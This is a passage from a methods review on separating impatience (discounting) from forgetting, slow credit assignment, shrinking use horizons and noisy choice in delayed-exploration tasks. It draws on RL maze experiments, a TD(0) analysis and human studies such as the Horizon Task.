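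As it stands, the active maze can't measure impatience. The step left to fetch the cue carries no penalty, and the schedule leaves time for it, so an agent that knew the rules and gave the final reward any weight would fetch the cue at every corridor length. An experimenter could fix this by penalizing that step. The cue raises the chance of a correct turn from one half to certainty, so it is worth 0.5γ^(T−1) at the start. With a penalty of 0.05, an agent with γ = 0.99 would fetch the cue only in mazes of up to 230 steps.

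Ni and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on the mazes, with ten runs of each. One used an LSTM, a recurrent network, and the other used a small transformer, which can look back directly at every earlier step. On the passive maze, the transformers succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTMs began to fail at 250, where they scored lower than an agent that walks to the junction and guesses. On the active maze, both kinds failed at 250, though transformers did better than LSTMs at lengths of around 100. Adding layers to the transformers helped up to that length but not beyond. Results were similar on Key-to-Door, an image-based task in which the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door it opens, and so needs credit assignment but little memory.

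They concluded that credit assignment was the bottleneck. The transformers could remember a cue for 1,500 steps, and their scores on the active maze showed that they reached the junction, so they had failed to learn the step to the left.

The discount factor may also have played a part. Ni and colleagues define the mazes without discounting but trained all the agents with γ = 0.99. At the first step, the advantage of going left is therefore 0.5 × 0.99^(T−1), which is 0.18 at 100 steps, 0.04 at 250 and 0.003 at 500. The network has to distinguish this shrinking difference from its own estimation errors. Discounting does little harm on the passive maze, because the turn at the junction is rewarded immediately. Discounting during training could therefore cause an agent to miss the cue, even though the best first move is the same for a patient and an impatient planner.

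### What has changed since 2023

In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran both mazes at lengths from 200 to 600. Their own agent encodes each step separately and keeps a running sum of the codes as its memory.

| Maze | LSTM, 2023 | Transformer, 2023 | LSTM, 2026 | Transformer, 2026 | Running sum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Falters from 250 | Succeeds up to 1,500 | Declines with length | Succeeds at 200–600 | Succeeds at 200–600 |
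| Active | Fails at 250 | Fails at 250 | Matches the running sum up to 400, declines at 600 | Scores lower than on the passive maze | Holds up at 200–600 |

An LSTM that copes with an active maze of 400 steps goes well past the length at which both 2023 agents failed, but the two experiments differ. Hwang and colleagues trained for 80,000 episodes, compared with 4,000 for the active maze in 2023, and reported the better of two runs, whereas Ni and colleagues averaged ten. They also changed the maze so that the agent sees its coordinates, the penalty depends on its movement at each step, a false cue appears at the start, and the maze blocks a first move towards the junction. Any of these differences could account for the better scores. Still, the newer results show that learning agents can succeed beyond 250 steps, and that a training discount of 0.99, which Hwang and colleagues kept, doesn't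 rule out success at 600.

Other recent work focuses on memory. A transformer can take in only a limited number of past steps, called its window, and cannot use a cue that falls outside it. *Decision Titan* (2026) demonstrates this with a T-maze in which the agent has to use a cue across six steps with a window of five. A plain decision transformer failed, and a version with an added long-term memory succeeded. In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), an agent learned which observations to keep and quickly did as well on the passive maze as one whose designers had given it a long enough memory.

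Memory length doesn't measure how much the agent has to remember, or whether it has to replace old information with new. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) varies the amount. The agent sees up to eight symbols, each paired with left or right, then waits ten steps and has to give the direction for one of them. It succeeded at least 99.6% of the time with two, four or eight pairs. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests replacement with the Endless T-Maze, a series of corridors in which each new cue replaces the last. A transformer called GTrXL did badly there even when its window was longer than the whole episode, possibly because it trains unstably when rewards are rare. An agent's score on a plain passive maze is therefore a poor guide to whether it can remember the result of a try in a task where it has to remember more or replace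 old information.

Some of these papers also use "credit assignment" to mean how a network learns what to store, whereas Ni and colleagues define it as working out which action was worth taking. *Memo* (2025) reports that agents that repeatedly summarise their past need much more training than those that can look back directly, because the learning signal has to travel through every summary. The difficulty of learning what to store arises even in the passive maze.

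*More Than Irrational* (2025) has the most important result for a delay test. It simulates agents with imperfect memory in a maze where they can find out which object marks the goal only by first visiting a room. With perfect memory, the agent looks once and goes to the goal. With a 40% chance of losing the memory, it learns to look for longer, and with a 70% chance, it goes back to check. With no memory, it skips the room and guesses, which is the best it can do because it would forget the object before it had to choose. An experimenter who saw only that it skipped the room couldn't tell it from an agent that doesn't care about the goal.

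### Which gap to lengthen

A task can test discounting by lengthening the use gap, keeping the result on display throughout, and closing both options until the gap is over. The display reduces the memory length to 1. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a ten-step T-maze that does this by showing the cue at every step. The agent sees the payoff of the try immediately, so any loss from exploring also comes immediately. Closing the options stops the agent from benefiting early from what it has learned.

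This arrangement doesn't control for credit assignment. That matters little for an agent that can work out the best plan from a description of the rules, such as a person with clear instructions or a planning program. An agent that learns by trial and error needs a separate check that it can learn over the same number of steps, for instance on "umbrella length". Without that check, if the agent stops exploring at 50 steps, an experimenter can't tell whether it discounts heavily or failed to learn. The display also doesn't control for what happens during the wait, or for whether the agent believes the later choices will come.

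Lengthening the result gap is the better choice when the options have to stay open, because the agent can't act on a result it hasn't seen. It also makes no demand on memory, as long as the result stays visible once it arrives. But it doesn't control when the agent counts the payoff of the try. An agent that counts it only when the result appears gives up more by exploring, so it looks less patient than it is.

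The payoff gap is a poor place for the delay if the study is about discounting and the agent learns from experience, because a long delay there interferes with learning to use the information as well as with learning to seek it. Putting the delay there suits studies of credit assignment, preferably in tasks with nothing to explore. If the agent knows the rules, the payoff gap works as well as the other positions, as long as the try itself is still rewarded immediately.

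A passive maze tests memory alone, because the agent gets the cue without having to fetch it. An active maze tests whether the agent can fetch information, keep it and use it. If the agent fails the active maze, it may have forgotten the cue or never learned to fetch it. If the experimenter adds a penalty for fetching the cue, the agent may also have decided that the cue was not worth the penalty.

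## Ruling out forgetting and failed learning

An agent may explore less as the delay grows because it forgets what it found, or because it never learned that exploring brings a reward. Either failure can produce the same decline in exploration as impatience, even in an agent that values a reward next month as much as one today.

### A discount curve made by forgetting

Suppose an agent doesn't discount, but at each step of the wait it has a 10% chance of losing the result of its try. After the wait it makes a single choice, which fixes its payoff for ten steps and leaves it no second chance to explore. In the running example, knowing the result adds an expected 10 × 0.15, or 1.5, to those payoffs. If the agent has forgotten the result, it takes the safe option and gains nothing. Before the try, the information is therefore worth

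1.5 × 0.9^d

An agent with perfect memory and γ = 0.9 values the same information at 0.88 × 0.9^d, so each extra step of delay removes a tenth of the value, as it does for the forgetful agent. When the try costs 0.2, the forgetful agent has a switching delay of 19, and an experimenter who assumed its memory was perfect would infer a γ of about 0.92. Doubling the cost helped to tell some discount curves apart, but here it shortens the switching delay by 7 steps for both agents.

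This agent knows how forgetful it is. An agent that doesn't know this will explore as much before long delays as before short ones, then choose badly after the long ones. Its final score falls as the delay grows but its exploration doesn't, so an experimenter should record score and exploration separately. Over many rounds, the agent may also learn that exploring before a long delay doesn't improve its score, and stop exploring before long delays.

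### A discount curve made by slow learning

An agent that learns by trial and error can show a falling curve without forgetting anything or discounting at all. In temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the total reward still to come from each state. The simplest version, TD(0), moves each estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. With no discounting and a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

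V(current) ← 0.9 × V(current) + 0.1 × [reward + V(next)]

Suppose the agent takes the exploratory path in every episode and receives a single reward of 1 at the end, and all its estimates start at 0. Let V_k(n) be the estimate, after n episodes, for the state that lies k updates back from the reward. The agent passes through the states in order, so when it updates one of them, the next state still has its estimate from the previous episode. This gives

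V_k(n) = 0.9 × V_k(n − 1) + 0.1 × V_{k−1}(n − 1), with V_0 = 1

The chance of getting at least k successes in n trials, when each trial succeeds with probability 0.1, obeys the same equation. If the last trial fails, the first n − 1 must contain at least k successes, and if it succeeds, they must contain at least k − 1. The starting values also match, because at least zero successes are certain and a positive number of successes is impossible in zero trials. V_k(n) is therefore the chance of at least k successes in n trials.

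With a delay of d, the state just after the try is d + 1 updates back from the reward. The table gives that state's estimated value.

| Delay d | Updates back, k | 50 episodes | 100 episodes | 200 episodes | 400 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

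The true value is 1 in every row. The agent now chooses between this path and a safe option that pays 0.2 more at the start and nothing later. After 50 episodes it explores at delays of up to 6, as an agent with a γ of about 0.8 would. After 100 episodes the limit is 11, which matches a γ of about 0.88, and after 200 it is 23, which matches a γ of about 0.94. With enough training the agent explores at any delay, as an agent without discounting should.

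After 50 episodes, the estimates stay near 1 at short delays and then drop steeply, so the curve looks more like the result of a fixed planning horizon than of exponential discounting. An experimenter who tested only two or three delays would probably miss this. The drop moves back by about one step every ten episodes.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) state in *RUDDER* that when rewards are delayed, temporal-difference learning needs a number of updates exponential in the delay to correct its bias. Doubling the training may therefore not be enough when the delay doubles.

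### Checks on memory

The easiest check is to run the task both with and without the result displayed. If the agent explores at longer delays with the display than without it, memory accounted for the difference. Any decline that remains has another cause, provided the agent reads the display. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 also has the 10% chance of forgetting at each step. Its switching delay is 11 without the display and 33 with it, and only the second figure reflects its discounting alone.

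The agent has to know about the display before it decides whether to explore, and the display should show only the result. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don’t want to know what you’re missing*, gave people a repeated choice in which the option that paid more immediately was worse in the long run. Showing them what the other option would have paid made them much worse at maximising long-term gains. Otto and Love concluded that the extra information emphasised how much better the short-term option looked at each step. In a delay task, a running count of what the agent gave up by exploring could have the same effect.

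If a permanent display might change the wait, the designer can hide the result and show it again just before the later choice. An unannounced reminder can improve the later choice but can't affect the decision to explore, while one announced in advance can affect both. Comparing the two versions separates an agent that merely forgets from one that declines to explore because it expects to forget. The unannounced version works only for a round or two, since an agent that has had one reminder will expect another.

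The designer can also ask the agent what the result was when it is time to use it. The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of memory because the uncertain option in the running example is bad 70% of the time, so an agent that remembers nothing and always answers "bad" is right in 70% of rounds. A better score is the share of "good" answers after good results minus the share of "good" answers after bad ones. If the agent remembers with probability r and otherwise guesses "good" with probability g, the two shares are r + (1 − r)g and (1 − r)g, so the score is r for any g. For the forgetful agent, it would be about 0.35 after ten steps.

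A person who expects the recall question may rehearse the answer during the wait. Asking in only a few randomly chosen rounds limits this but doesn't remove it. Also, an agent that chose not to explore has nothing to recall, so recall at long delays can be measured only in the agents or rounds where exploration still happened, and these may be the ones with the best memory.

Showing every agent the result of the uncertain option, without making it give up any reward, avoids that selection. The result appears at the same distance from the later choice as in the main task. The passive maze of Ni and colleagues works this way. An impatient agent can still do well, because the payoff is immediate by the time it uses the information. If an agent uses information it was given 20 steps earlier, but won't give up reward to get that information at the same delay, the main task didn't exceed its memory.

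Together, the checks give a different pattern for most causes of a falling curve.

| Why exploration falls with delay | Display announced in advance | Recall at the later choice | Free information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets, and allows for it | Explores at longer delays | Poor | Often fails to use it |
| Wrongly expects to forget | Explores at longer delays | Good | Uses it |
| Never learned what to do with the result | No change | Good | Fails to use it |
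| Never learned that exploring pays | No change | Good | Uses it |
| Impatient | No change | Good | Uses it |

An agent that wrongly expects to forget is easy to misdiagnose. Suppose it doesn't discount and has perfect memory, but believes it has a 20% chance of losing the result at each step. It values the information at 1.5 × 0.8^d and has a switching delay of 9. It will pass a recall test at any delay, so an experimenter who ran only that test would rule out memory as the cause and call the agent impatient. If a reminder is announced and the agent believes the announcement, it will explore at every delay. Practice rounds with the reminder should come first, so that the agent has reason to believe it.

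An agent that correctly expects to forget what it learns makes no mistake by skipping exploration. This was true of the agent without memory in *More Than Irrational*, which skipped the informative room.

### What memory load does to people

If forgetting can be mistaken for impatience, giving people something else to remember should make them look more short-sighted. *Working-Memory Load and Temporal Myopia in Dynamic Decision-Making* (Worthy, Otto and Maddox, 2012) reports two experiments that tested this with repeated choices between two options. The "Decreasing" option always gave a larger immediate reward but lowered later rewards from both options, while the other gave a smaller immediate reward but raised later rewards from both. Some participants made these choices while doing a second task that occupied their working memory.

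In each experiment, Worthy and colleagues arranged the rewards so that the Decreasing option was the worse choice overall in one condition and the better choice in the other. People under load chose it more often than people without load in both conditions. They therefore did worse when patience was the better strategy, and better when it wasn't. This rules out the idea that load simply makes people choose badly, since that would have hurt them in both conditions.

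The result doesn't show that load makes people care less about later rewards. Participants had to learn from experience how each choice changed later payoffs, and a second task can stop someone from noticing such a pattern. Worthy and colleagues themselves caution that load doesn't necessarily change how people weigh immediate against delayed benefits.

Telling people the delays avoids this problem, but random answers could still be mistaken for a higher discount rate. In *Impulsive Decision Making and Working Memory*, Hinson, Jameson and Whitney (2003) asked people to choose between sooner and later sums of money under different memory loads, and repeated the test with real money. Estimated discount rates were higher under load. Franco-Watkins and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that load had made people's answers more random, which could account for the higher estimates.

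Suppose a woman normally picks the later sum in 16 of 20 questions. Under load she answers a quarter of the questions at random, so on average she picks it 14.5 times and looks less patient. Under the same load, a man who normally picks it 4 times picks it 5.5 times on average and looks more patient. Random answers pull everyone towards picking the later sum half the time, so the direction of the apparent change depends on where the person started.

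*The neurocognitive role of working memory load* (2023) reports the same increase in randomness in a learning task, where people under load gave less attention to the difference in value between their options. In *Working Memory Depletion Affects Intertemporal Choice Among Internet Addicts and Healthy Controls* (2021), both groups had higher discount rates when the memory task was harder. This fits the theory in *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) that people discount more when load prevents them from thinking a trade-off through, but it also fits random answering. However, in at least one experiment, people made more patient choices under load.

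Testing exploration at several delays can reveal random choice. Suppose an agent would always explore at short delays and never at long ones. If it instead chooses at random on a quarter of trials, its exploration rates become 87.5% and 12.5%. Impatience can explain the drop at short delays but not the rise at long ones.

Load may also interfere with planning. *Of goals and habits* (2013) describes an experiment by Otto and colleagues in which people under high memory load relied less on a mental model of the task when choosing. Someone who stops planning ahead may overlook what she would learn from trying an option. She would then be more like the diner who ignores future learning than the impatient diner.

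Memory and patience may go together across individuals as well. In *Impulsive Choice Predicts Poor Working Memory in Male Rats* (2014), the rats that chose the sooner reward more often also remembered information for less time, although an earlier experiment with a different memory test had found no such link. If the link is real, the subjects that look most impatient in a delay task are also the most likely to have forgotten the result. An average memory score for the group wouldn't rule out forgetting in those subjects, so each subject needs its own score.

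### Checks on learning

No memory check can distinguish an impatient agent from one that never learned that exploring is eventually rewarded. To tell them apart, the designer has to change what the agent has learned or remove the need to learn it.

The designer can tell a person or a planning program what they would give up by exploring, when the result will become useful, and how many choices it can improve. Slow learning of these rules then can't explain a refusal to explore. If exploration falls with delay when the agent has to discover the rules but not when it reads them, the decline came from difficulty learning them.

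Many artificial agents can't use a description, so the designer can instead force the exploratory path for a number of early episodes and then let the agent choose, as the TD(0) example assumed. Without forcing, the agent starts with an estimate of 0 for exploring, finds that the safe option yields 0.2 more, and takes the safe option. If it chooses between the two at random a tenth of the time, it explores in about one episode in twenty, so exploring fifty times takes about a thousand episodes. If it never chooses at random, it may never explore. The forced episodes should include every delay that the test will use. Otherwise, an agent trained only on short delays may refuse a long one merely because it hasn't encountered it before.

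Forcing the path also makes it safe to train until the curve stops moving, which is the next check. In the TD(0) example, stopping at 50 episodes would give a switching delay of 6, but testing again at 100 and 200 would show the delay increasing. A curve can also stop moving because the agent has stopped exploring and no longer receives evidence about exploration. The designer should therefore accept the curve as final only if a further block of forced episodes doesn't move it.

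A quicker remedy is Monte Carlo learning, in which the agent moves each estimate towards the total reward that followed, without going through the estimates in between. With a learning rate of 0.1, every estimate along the path reaches 1 − 0.9^n after n episodes, or 0.99 after 50, whatever the delay, so the false discount curve disappears. If the same agent stops exploring at long delays under TD(0) but continues under Monte Carlo learning, it didn't stop because of impatience.

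Monte Carlo learning is sensitive to noise, however. As Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out, it has to average over everything that might happen between the action and the end of the episode. Suppose each of 25 waiting steps brings a random payoff of +1 or −1. Their total has a standard deviation of 5, and an estimate with a learning rate of 0.1 fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 1.15, more than the reward the agent is trying to detect. Leaving random payoffs out of the wait avoids this problem.

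Arjona-Medina and colleagues handle the delay differently, by training a network to predict an episode's total reward from the events so far. Whenever the prediction changes, they credit the change to the step that caused it. If fetching a key makes success likely, the agent receives most of the reward for fetching the key. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged, and on artificial tasks with delayed rewards their agent learned exponentially faster than a standard temporal-difference method. Their algorithms assume no discounting. That assumption suits a check on learning, but the method would spoil a measurement of patience, because it moves the later reward to the moment the agent explores and leaves a discounting agent with little delay to discount.

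When none of these changes is possible, the designer can measure the agent's learning speed and final estimate separately. If the TD(0) agent discounts with γ = 0.9, its estimate at every stage of training is 0.9^d times the figure in the table. At delays of 0, 5, 10 and 20, its estimates settle at 1, 0.59, 0.35 and 0.12, while the estimates of the agent without discounting all settle at 1. At these delays, both agents need about 7, 57, 107 and 207 episodes to get halfway to their final estimates. A longer delay therefore slows learning equally in both agents but lowers the final estimate only in the one that discounts. Reporting only the average over training mixes these two effects.

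### When people learn less from delayed feedback

People can also neglect delayed consequences for reasons unrelated to when they are paid. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) had people learn the point values of six colours or patterns by choosing between pairs of them. Each choice earned two amounts, one shown immediately and the other after the next choice. Both counted equally towards a payment at the end of the study, so discounting gave participants no reason to treat them differently.

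In the two main experiments, the immediate amount nevertheless influenced choices 2.4 and 1.4 times as much as the delayed one. With colours, people chose correctly 88% of the time when the better option had the larger immediate amount and the worse one had the larger delayed amount, but only 53% of the time when the reverse was true. An observer who assumed people had learned the values correctly would have called them impatient. People also remembered the delayed amounts less accurately than the immediate ones, which suggests that part of the problem arose during learning.

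The bias grew over the experiment's 105 choices, whereas the TD(0) agent's false impatience fades with practice. Cotet and colleagues favour the explanation that people learn more slowly from delayed feedback, and in the experiment with colours they estimated learning rates of 0.27 for the immediate amounts and 0.14 for the delayed ones. But if people differed only in how fast they learned the two amounts, the bias should shrink. At these rates a person would have learned 79% of an immediate amount and 53% of a delayed one after five observations, but 99.8% and 95% after twenty. The growing bias fits better with a lasting difference in how much weight people give the two amounts. The model comparisons weakly support this. Across four experiments with 263 people, a difference in weight alone best fit 31% of people, a difference in learning rate alone 13%, both together 22%, and neither the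 remaining third.

Extra experience that participants don't choose for themselves may not remove the bias either. Cotet and colleagues had 57 people watch someone else make 63 choices before making 42 of their own, and immediate feedback still had about 1.8 times the influence of delayed feedback. The bias also wasn't reliably related to ordinary impatience. In one experiment, people with a stronger bias were more willing to take less money today instead of more in a month, but a later experiment found no such relation.

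The delay was only one trial and nobody had to pay to explore, so these figures don't show the extent to which learning would distort a switching delay. The payment scheme is worth copying because participants receive the whole amount at the end of the session, whatever they choose and whenever its result becomes useful. They have no earlier payment to prefer, so any remaining fall in exploration needs another explanation.

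### The training discount and the agent's patience

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms have a discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count in training updates. The trained agent's choices can show more or less patience than the discount factor suggests.

The TD(0) agent trained with a discount factor (γ) of 1, but after 50 episodes it still behaved as though γ were 0.8. Episode boundaries can also make an agent less patient than its γ suggests. If the agent explores in one episode and can use the result only in the next, a standard algorithm that treats the end of an episode as final gives the later payoff no weight, even when γ is 1.

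An agent can also explore at delays where, by the formula, it should refuse. This can happen because the algorithm discounts once for each step it processes, and these need not be the steps of the task. If a simulator skips a ten-step wait in a single jump, an algorithm with a discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the later payoff by 0.9 for the wait, instead of the 0.35 it would apply over ten separate steps. An agent trained to copy demonstrations may have no discount factor in its algorithm, but it can still acquire the patience or impatience of whoever it copies.

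A designer who controls the training can test how far the discount factor governs the behaviour by training the same agent twice with different values. In the running example with ten later uses, the switching delay should be 14 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 33 for 0.95. If both agents switch at 6, something other than the discount factor is causing the switch, and the memory and learning checks can help to identify it. If the switching delays are near 14 and 33, they match the formula, and the experimenter has some reason to attribute the curve to discounting.

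## Keeping everything else equal as the delay grows

A designer who adds twenty steps between when an agent tries an option and when it can first use what it learned wants to change only how long the agent waits for the benefit. But the longer wait may also leave fewer chances to use the information or make the benefit less certain. Either change can stop an agent from exploring even if it doesn't discount future rewards.

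### Fewer chances to use the information

Many tasks have a fixed length, so a longer delay leaves fewer chances to use the information. Suppose a round of the running example has ten steps after the try, and the delay takes up the first d of them. The information is then worth 0.15 × (10 − d) to an agent that doesn't discount. At d = 8 that is 0.30, more than the 0.2 it gives up by exploring, so the agent explores. At d = 9 it is only 0.15, so the agent doesn't explore. An experimenter who assumed ten uses at every delay would infer a γ of about 0.86 for this agent, whose γ is actually 1.

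A fixed length also hides differences between patient agents, because the uses run out before discounting has had much effect.

| Discount factor γ | Switching delay, ten steps after the try | Switching delay, ten uses at every delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 195 |
| 1 | 8 | never stops |

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information*, found that participants explored more when they expected to encounter the same option more often in the future. A person who explores less at long delays in a fixed-length task may therefore be responding correctly to having fewer uses left after the delay.

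The remedy is to give the agent the same number of uses after the information arrives, whatever the delay, and to tell it that number before it decides. When Rich and Gureckis left the number of future encounters unknown in a second set of experiments, people relied on how often an option came up compared with others. Options come up less often per minute when the delay is long, so a participant who has to guess the number of uses may guess too low. An on-screen counter showing ten later choices avoids this.

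With ten uses at every delay, rounds with longer delays take longer. The designer can make all rounds the same length by adding empty steps after the last use. If the longest delay is 30, a round with a delay of 5 gets 25 empty steps at the end, and every round lasts 41 steps, including the try.

### Doubt that the benefit will come

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 believes that each step carries a 5% chance of losing the later choices. Each step of delay then multiplies the value of the information by 0.95 twice, once for discounting and once for this risk, so the agent behaves as though γ were 0.9025. With ten uses, its switching delay falls from 33 to 14, the same as for an agent with γ = 0.9 that believes there is no such risk.

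Tannira and Bettencourt express this with rates. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a discount rate of −ln γ per step, and a constant risk of losing the reward adds its own rate to that. Here each rate is about 0.051, and the total is about 0.103. Whether the agent waits depends on the difference between this total and the reward's growth rate, so slower growth has the same effect on choices as faster discounting. By the same reasoning, the same person should appear to discount food more steeply than money, because food spoils. A risk-averse person also appears to discount volatile rewards more steeply. Tannira and Bettencourt recommend that experimenters vary growth, volatility and perishability separately from the risk of losing the reward, because choices alone reveal only the combined effect.

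Information can also go out of date. Suppose that on each step there is a 5% chance that the uncertain option's quality is redrawn, with the usual 0.3 chance of being good. An agent that saw a good result k steps ago should now believe the option is good with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95^k. This probability is just above 0.5, the payoff of the safe option, after 24 steps and just below it after 25. A good result from 25 or more steps ago therefore no longer justifies choosing the uncertain option for its immediate payoff.

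The designer should therefore guarantee that the later choices will happen and that the option's quality stays fixed for the round. Practice rounds at every delay, including the longest, give the agent a reason to believe the guarantee. The designer can also ask people how likely they think the later choices are. If their answers fall as the delay grows, they don't believe the guarantee. If the agent is a program, the designer can instead check that no time limit in the simulator cuts long rounds short.

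Sometimes the risk of losing the benefit is real, as when online participants lose their connection. The designer can then make the total risk equal at every delay by announcing an added chance of cancellation at the shorter ones. If the risk is 1% per step and the longest delay is 20 steps, about 18% of rounds at that delay lose the benefit. Adding an 18% chance of cancellation at d = 0 and a 10% chance at d = 10 raises the total risk at those delays to about 18% as well.

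### What happens during the wait

The wait must be the same whether or not the agent explores. Suppose instead that only an explorer has to wait, while an agent that takes the safe option collects another 0.5 on each step until the ten later choices begin. Exploring then loses 0.2 + 0.5d and gains 1.5, so an agent that doesn't discount explores at d = 2 but not at d = 3, because it would miss too much reward while waiting. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that such opportunity costs can contribute much more to apparent impatience over short periods than the risk of dying does.

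Imposing the wait on everyone removes this loss within a round, but long-delay rounds may still pay less per minute. Without the empty steps at the end, a round takes 11 steps with no delay and 41 with a delay of 30, for the same earnings. A person paid by the round may start rushing or lose interest in the long rounds. If all rounds are the same length and their number is fixed, neither the delay nor hurried choices affect earnings per minute.

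Even when everyone has to sit through the wait, boredom can make their later choices careless. If people make 40% of those choices at random, what they learned by exploring can improve only the other 60%, and its undiscounted value drops from 1.5 to 0.9. People who expect to be careless after a long wait therefore have less reason to explore before it. A short, undemanding activity, the same at every delay, is safer than a blank screen that people stop watching.

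Anticipation can have the opposite effect. Tannira and Bettencourt model dread as a penalty on every step before a loss, proportional to the size of the loss. If a person's discount rate is 0.05 and the dread is 0.025, even a very distant loss weighs at least half as much as an immediate one. Looking forward to a gain works the same way and makes a person seem more patient. In a delay task, someone who has seen a good result may enjoy waiting to use it. She can't look forward in this way to a result she hasn't seen, so a difference between equally long waits before and after the result would suggest anticipation, although suspense might also be pleasant or unpleasant.

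### Noisier choices at long delays

Rounds with long delays are usually harder to explain, and participants see the consequences of their choices less often. If this makes people choose at random more often, exploration falls without anyone discounting more. Suppose a patient person chooses at random on 10% of rounds at a short delay, 40% at a medium one and 80% at a long one, and otherwise always explores. Her exploration rates are 95%, 80% and 60%. Averaged over many people, rates like these could easily be mistaken for a discount curve.

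The rate can fall below half if participants' guesses favour the safe option, but not if they guess evenly between the two options. Guesses may favour the safe option if it is always on the left, or if the computer selects it when the participant does nothing. The designer should randomise the positions and require a response for either option.

To measure random choice at each delay, the designer can include rounds with the same screens and the same wait in which both options are known and one is clearly worse, for instance 0.5 against 0.3. Random guesses pick the worse option half the time, so an error rate of 20% means that 40% of choices are random. If the exploration rate at that delay is 60%, guesses account for 20 percentage points. The other 40 points come from the remaining 60% of choices, which the person made deliberately, so she explored on two-thirds of those.

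This correction assumes that people are equally careless in both kinds of round, which may not be true if the known options are much easier to compare. It also misses people who consistently follow a wrong rule. Asking participants at each delay when they will be able to use the result, and how many choices it can improve, catches more of these misunderstandings.

### Liking uncertainty and wanting information

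An agent may try an uncertain option because it likes uncertainty, whether or not it can use the result. Liking or disliking uncertainty changes how long a delay the agent will accept, but not how much it cares about the future. If the agent in the running example with γ = 0.9 and ten uses gets an extra 0.1 from trying the option because it likes uncertainty, its switching delay rises from 14 to 20. If it gets an extra 0.25, which is more than the try costs, it will try the option at every delay. A dislike worth 0.2 doubles the effective cost and shortens the switching delay to 7.

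These attitudes may also vary with the situation. According to *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people generally approached uncertainty but chose better-known objects when their overall uncertainty was highest. If a long delay leaves people unsure about the rest of the round as well as the option, they may avoid the option because their overall uncertainty is high.

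Curiosity differs from liking uncertainty because a curious agent wants to see the result. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* argues that people may value information beyond its practical use, which would help explain why participants in exploration studies often gather more information than is optimal. A curious agent may give up reward to see a result that arrives too late to help it, and so look very patient.

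### The Horizon Task

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Horizon Task, which separates information seeking from a general liking for uncertainty. In each game, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's payoffs vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8. One machine averages 40 or 60 points, and the other's average differs from it by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30.

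The computer sets the first four plays. The participant plays one machine once and the other three times in games with unequal information, and each machine twice in games with equal information. She then makes either one or six free choices, and the display shows her the number in advance.

Wilson and colleagues compared only the first free choice of each game. Up to that point, the two kinds of game differ only in how many choices remain. By later choices, people have mostly played the machine that looked better and so know more about it, which makes it hard to tell whether they are choosing it for its high payoff or because it is familiar.

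When only one choice remains, information has no further use, so a preference for the less-played machine must come from something else, such as curiosity or a liking for uncertainty. If the preference is stronger with six choices left, the increase is evidence that people want information they can use. Wilson and colleagues call this increase directed exploration. In games with equal information, people can learn as much from one machine as from the other, so Wilson and colleagues took choices of the machine with the lower average so far as a sign of randomness. They use the term random exploration for the increase in randomness when more choices remain.

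To put a number on both, they scored each machine as

score = average payoff seen + α × information + side bias

and assumed that people choose the machine with the higher score after some random noise. The coefficient α is an information bonus in points, the amount by which the less-played machine can trail the other and still be equally attractive.

Thirty-one students played 320 games each. With six choices left, they chose the less-played machine about half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. Having six choices left instead of one raised the information bonus in 25 of the 30 people analysed, and decision noise in 28. The average bonus was larger than an optimal player's, which is one reason not to infer a discount factor directly from it.

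*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the single-choice games control for each person's attitude to ambiguity and ordinary variability, which works as long as those stay the same when more choices remain. For example, people are more drawn to the less-played machine when the task takes points away than when it awards them, but the shift is similar with one choice left and with six, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. A delay task needs the same consistency, because if exploring means paying a fee at some delays and accepting a smaller prize at others, the framing alone could change how often people explore.

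Noise may be a way of exploring. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes random exploration as noise added to the options' values, so that people sometimes choose an option that looks worse. It reports evidence that people increase the noise when it is more useful. In a delay task, they could therefore explore more at short delays than at long ones, even if they never work out what a particular try would teach them. Rounds with equal information at each delay would reveal the change in noise.

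The original task changes how many later choices can use the information gained by exploring, so it can't measure discounting by itself. To adapt it, a designer can keep six free choices and put a wait of d steps between the first and the other five. The designer can then measure the information bonus at each delay and compare it with the bonus in single-choice games of the same length.

### Showing the result of the option not chosen

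Another control is to show the agent the rewards from both options after every choice. Choosing the uncertain option then gives no extra information, so an agent that explores only to gain information should take whichever option looks better for the current step.

In *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration*, Jahn, Grohn and colleagues (2023) tried this with three monkeys choosing between options that delivered up to ten drops of juice. The monkeys saw four sample rewards and then made either one choice or four. In some sessions they saw only the outcome of the option they chose, and in others they saw both outcomes.

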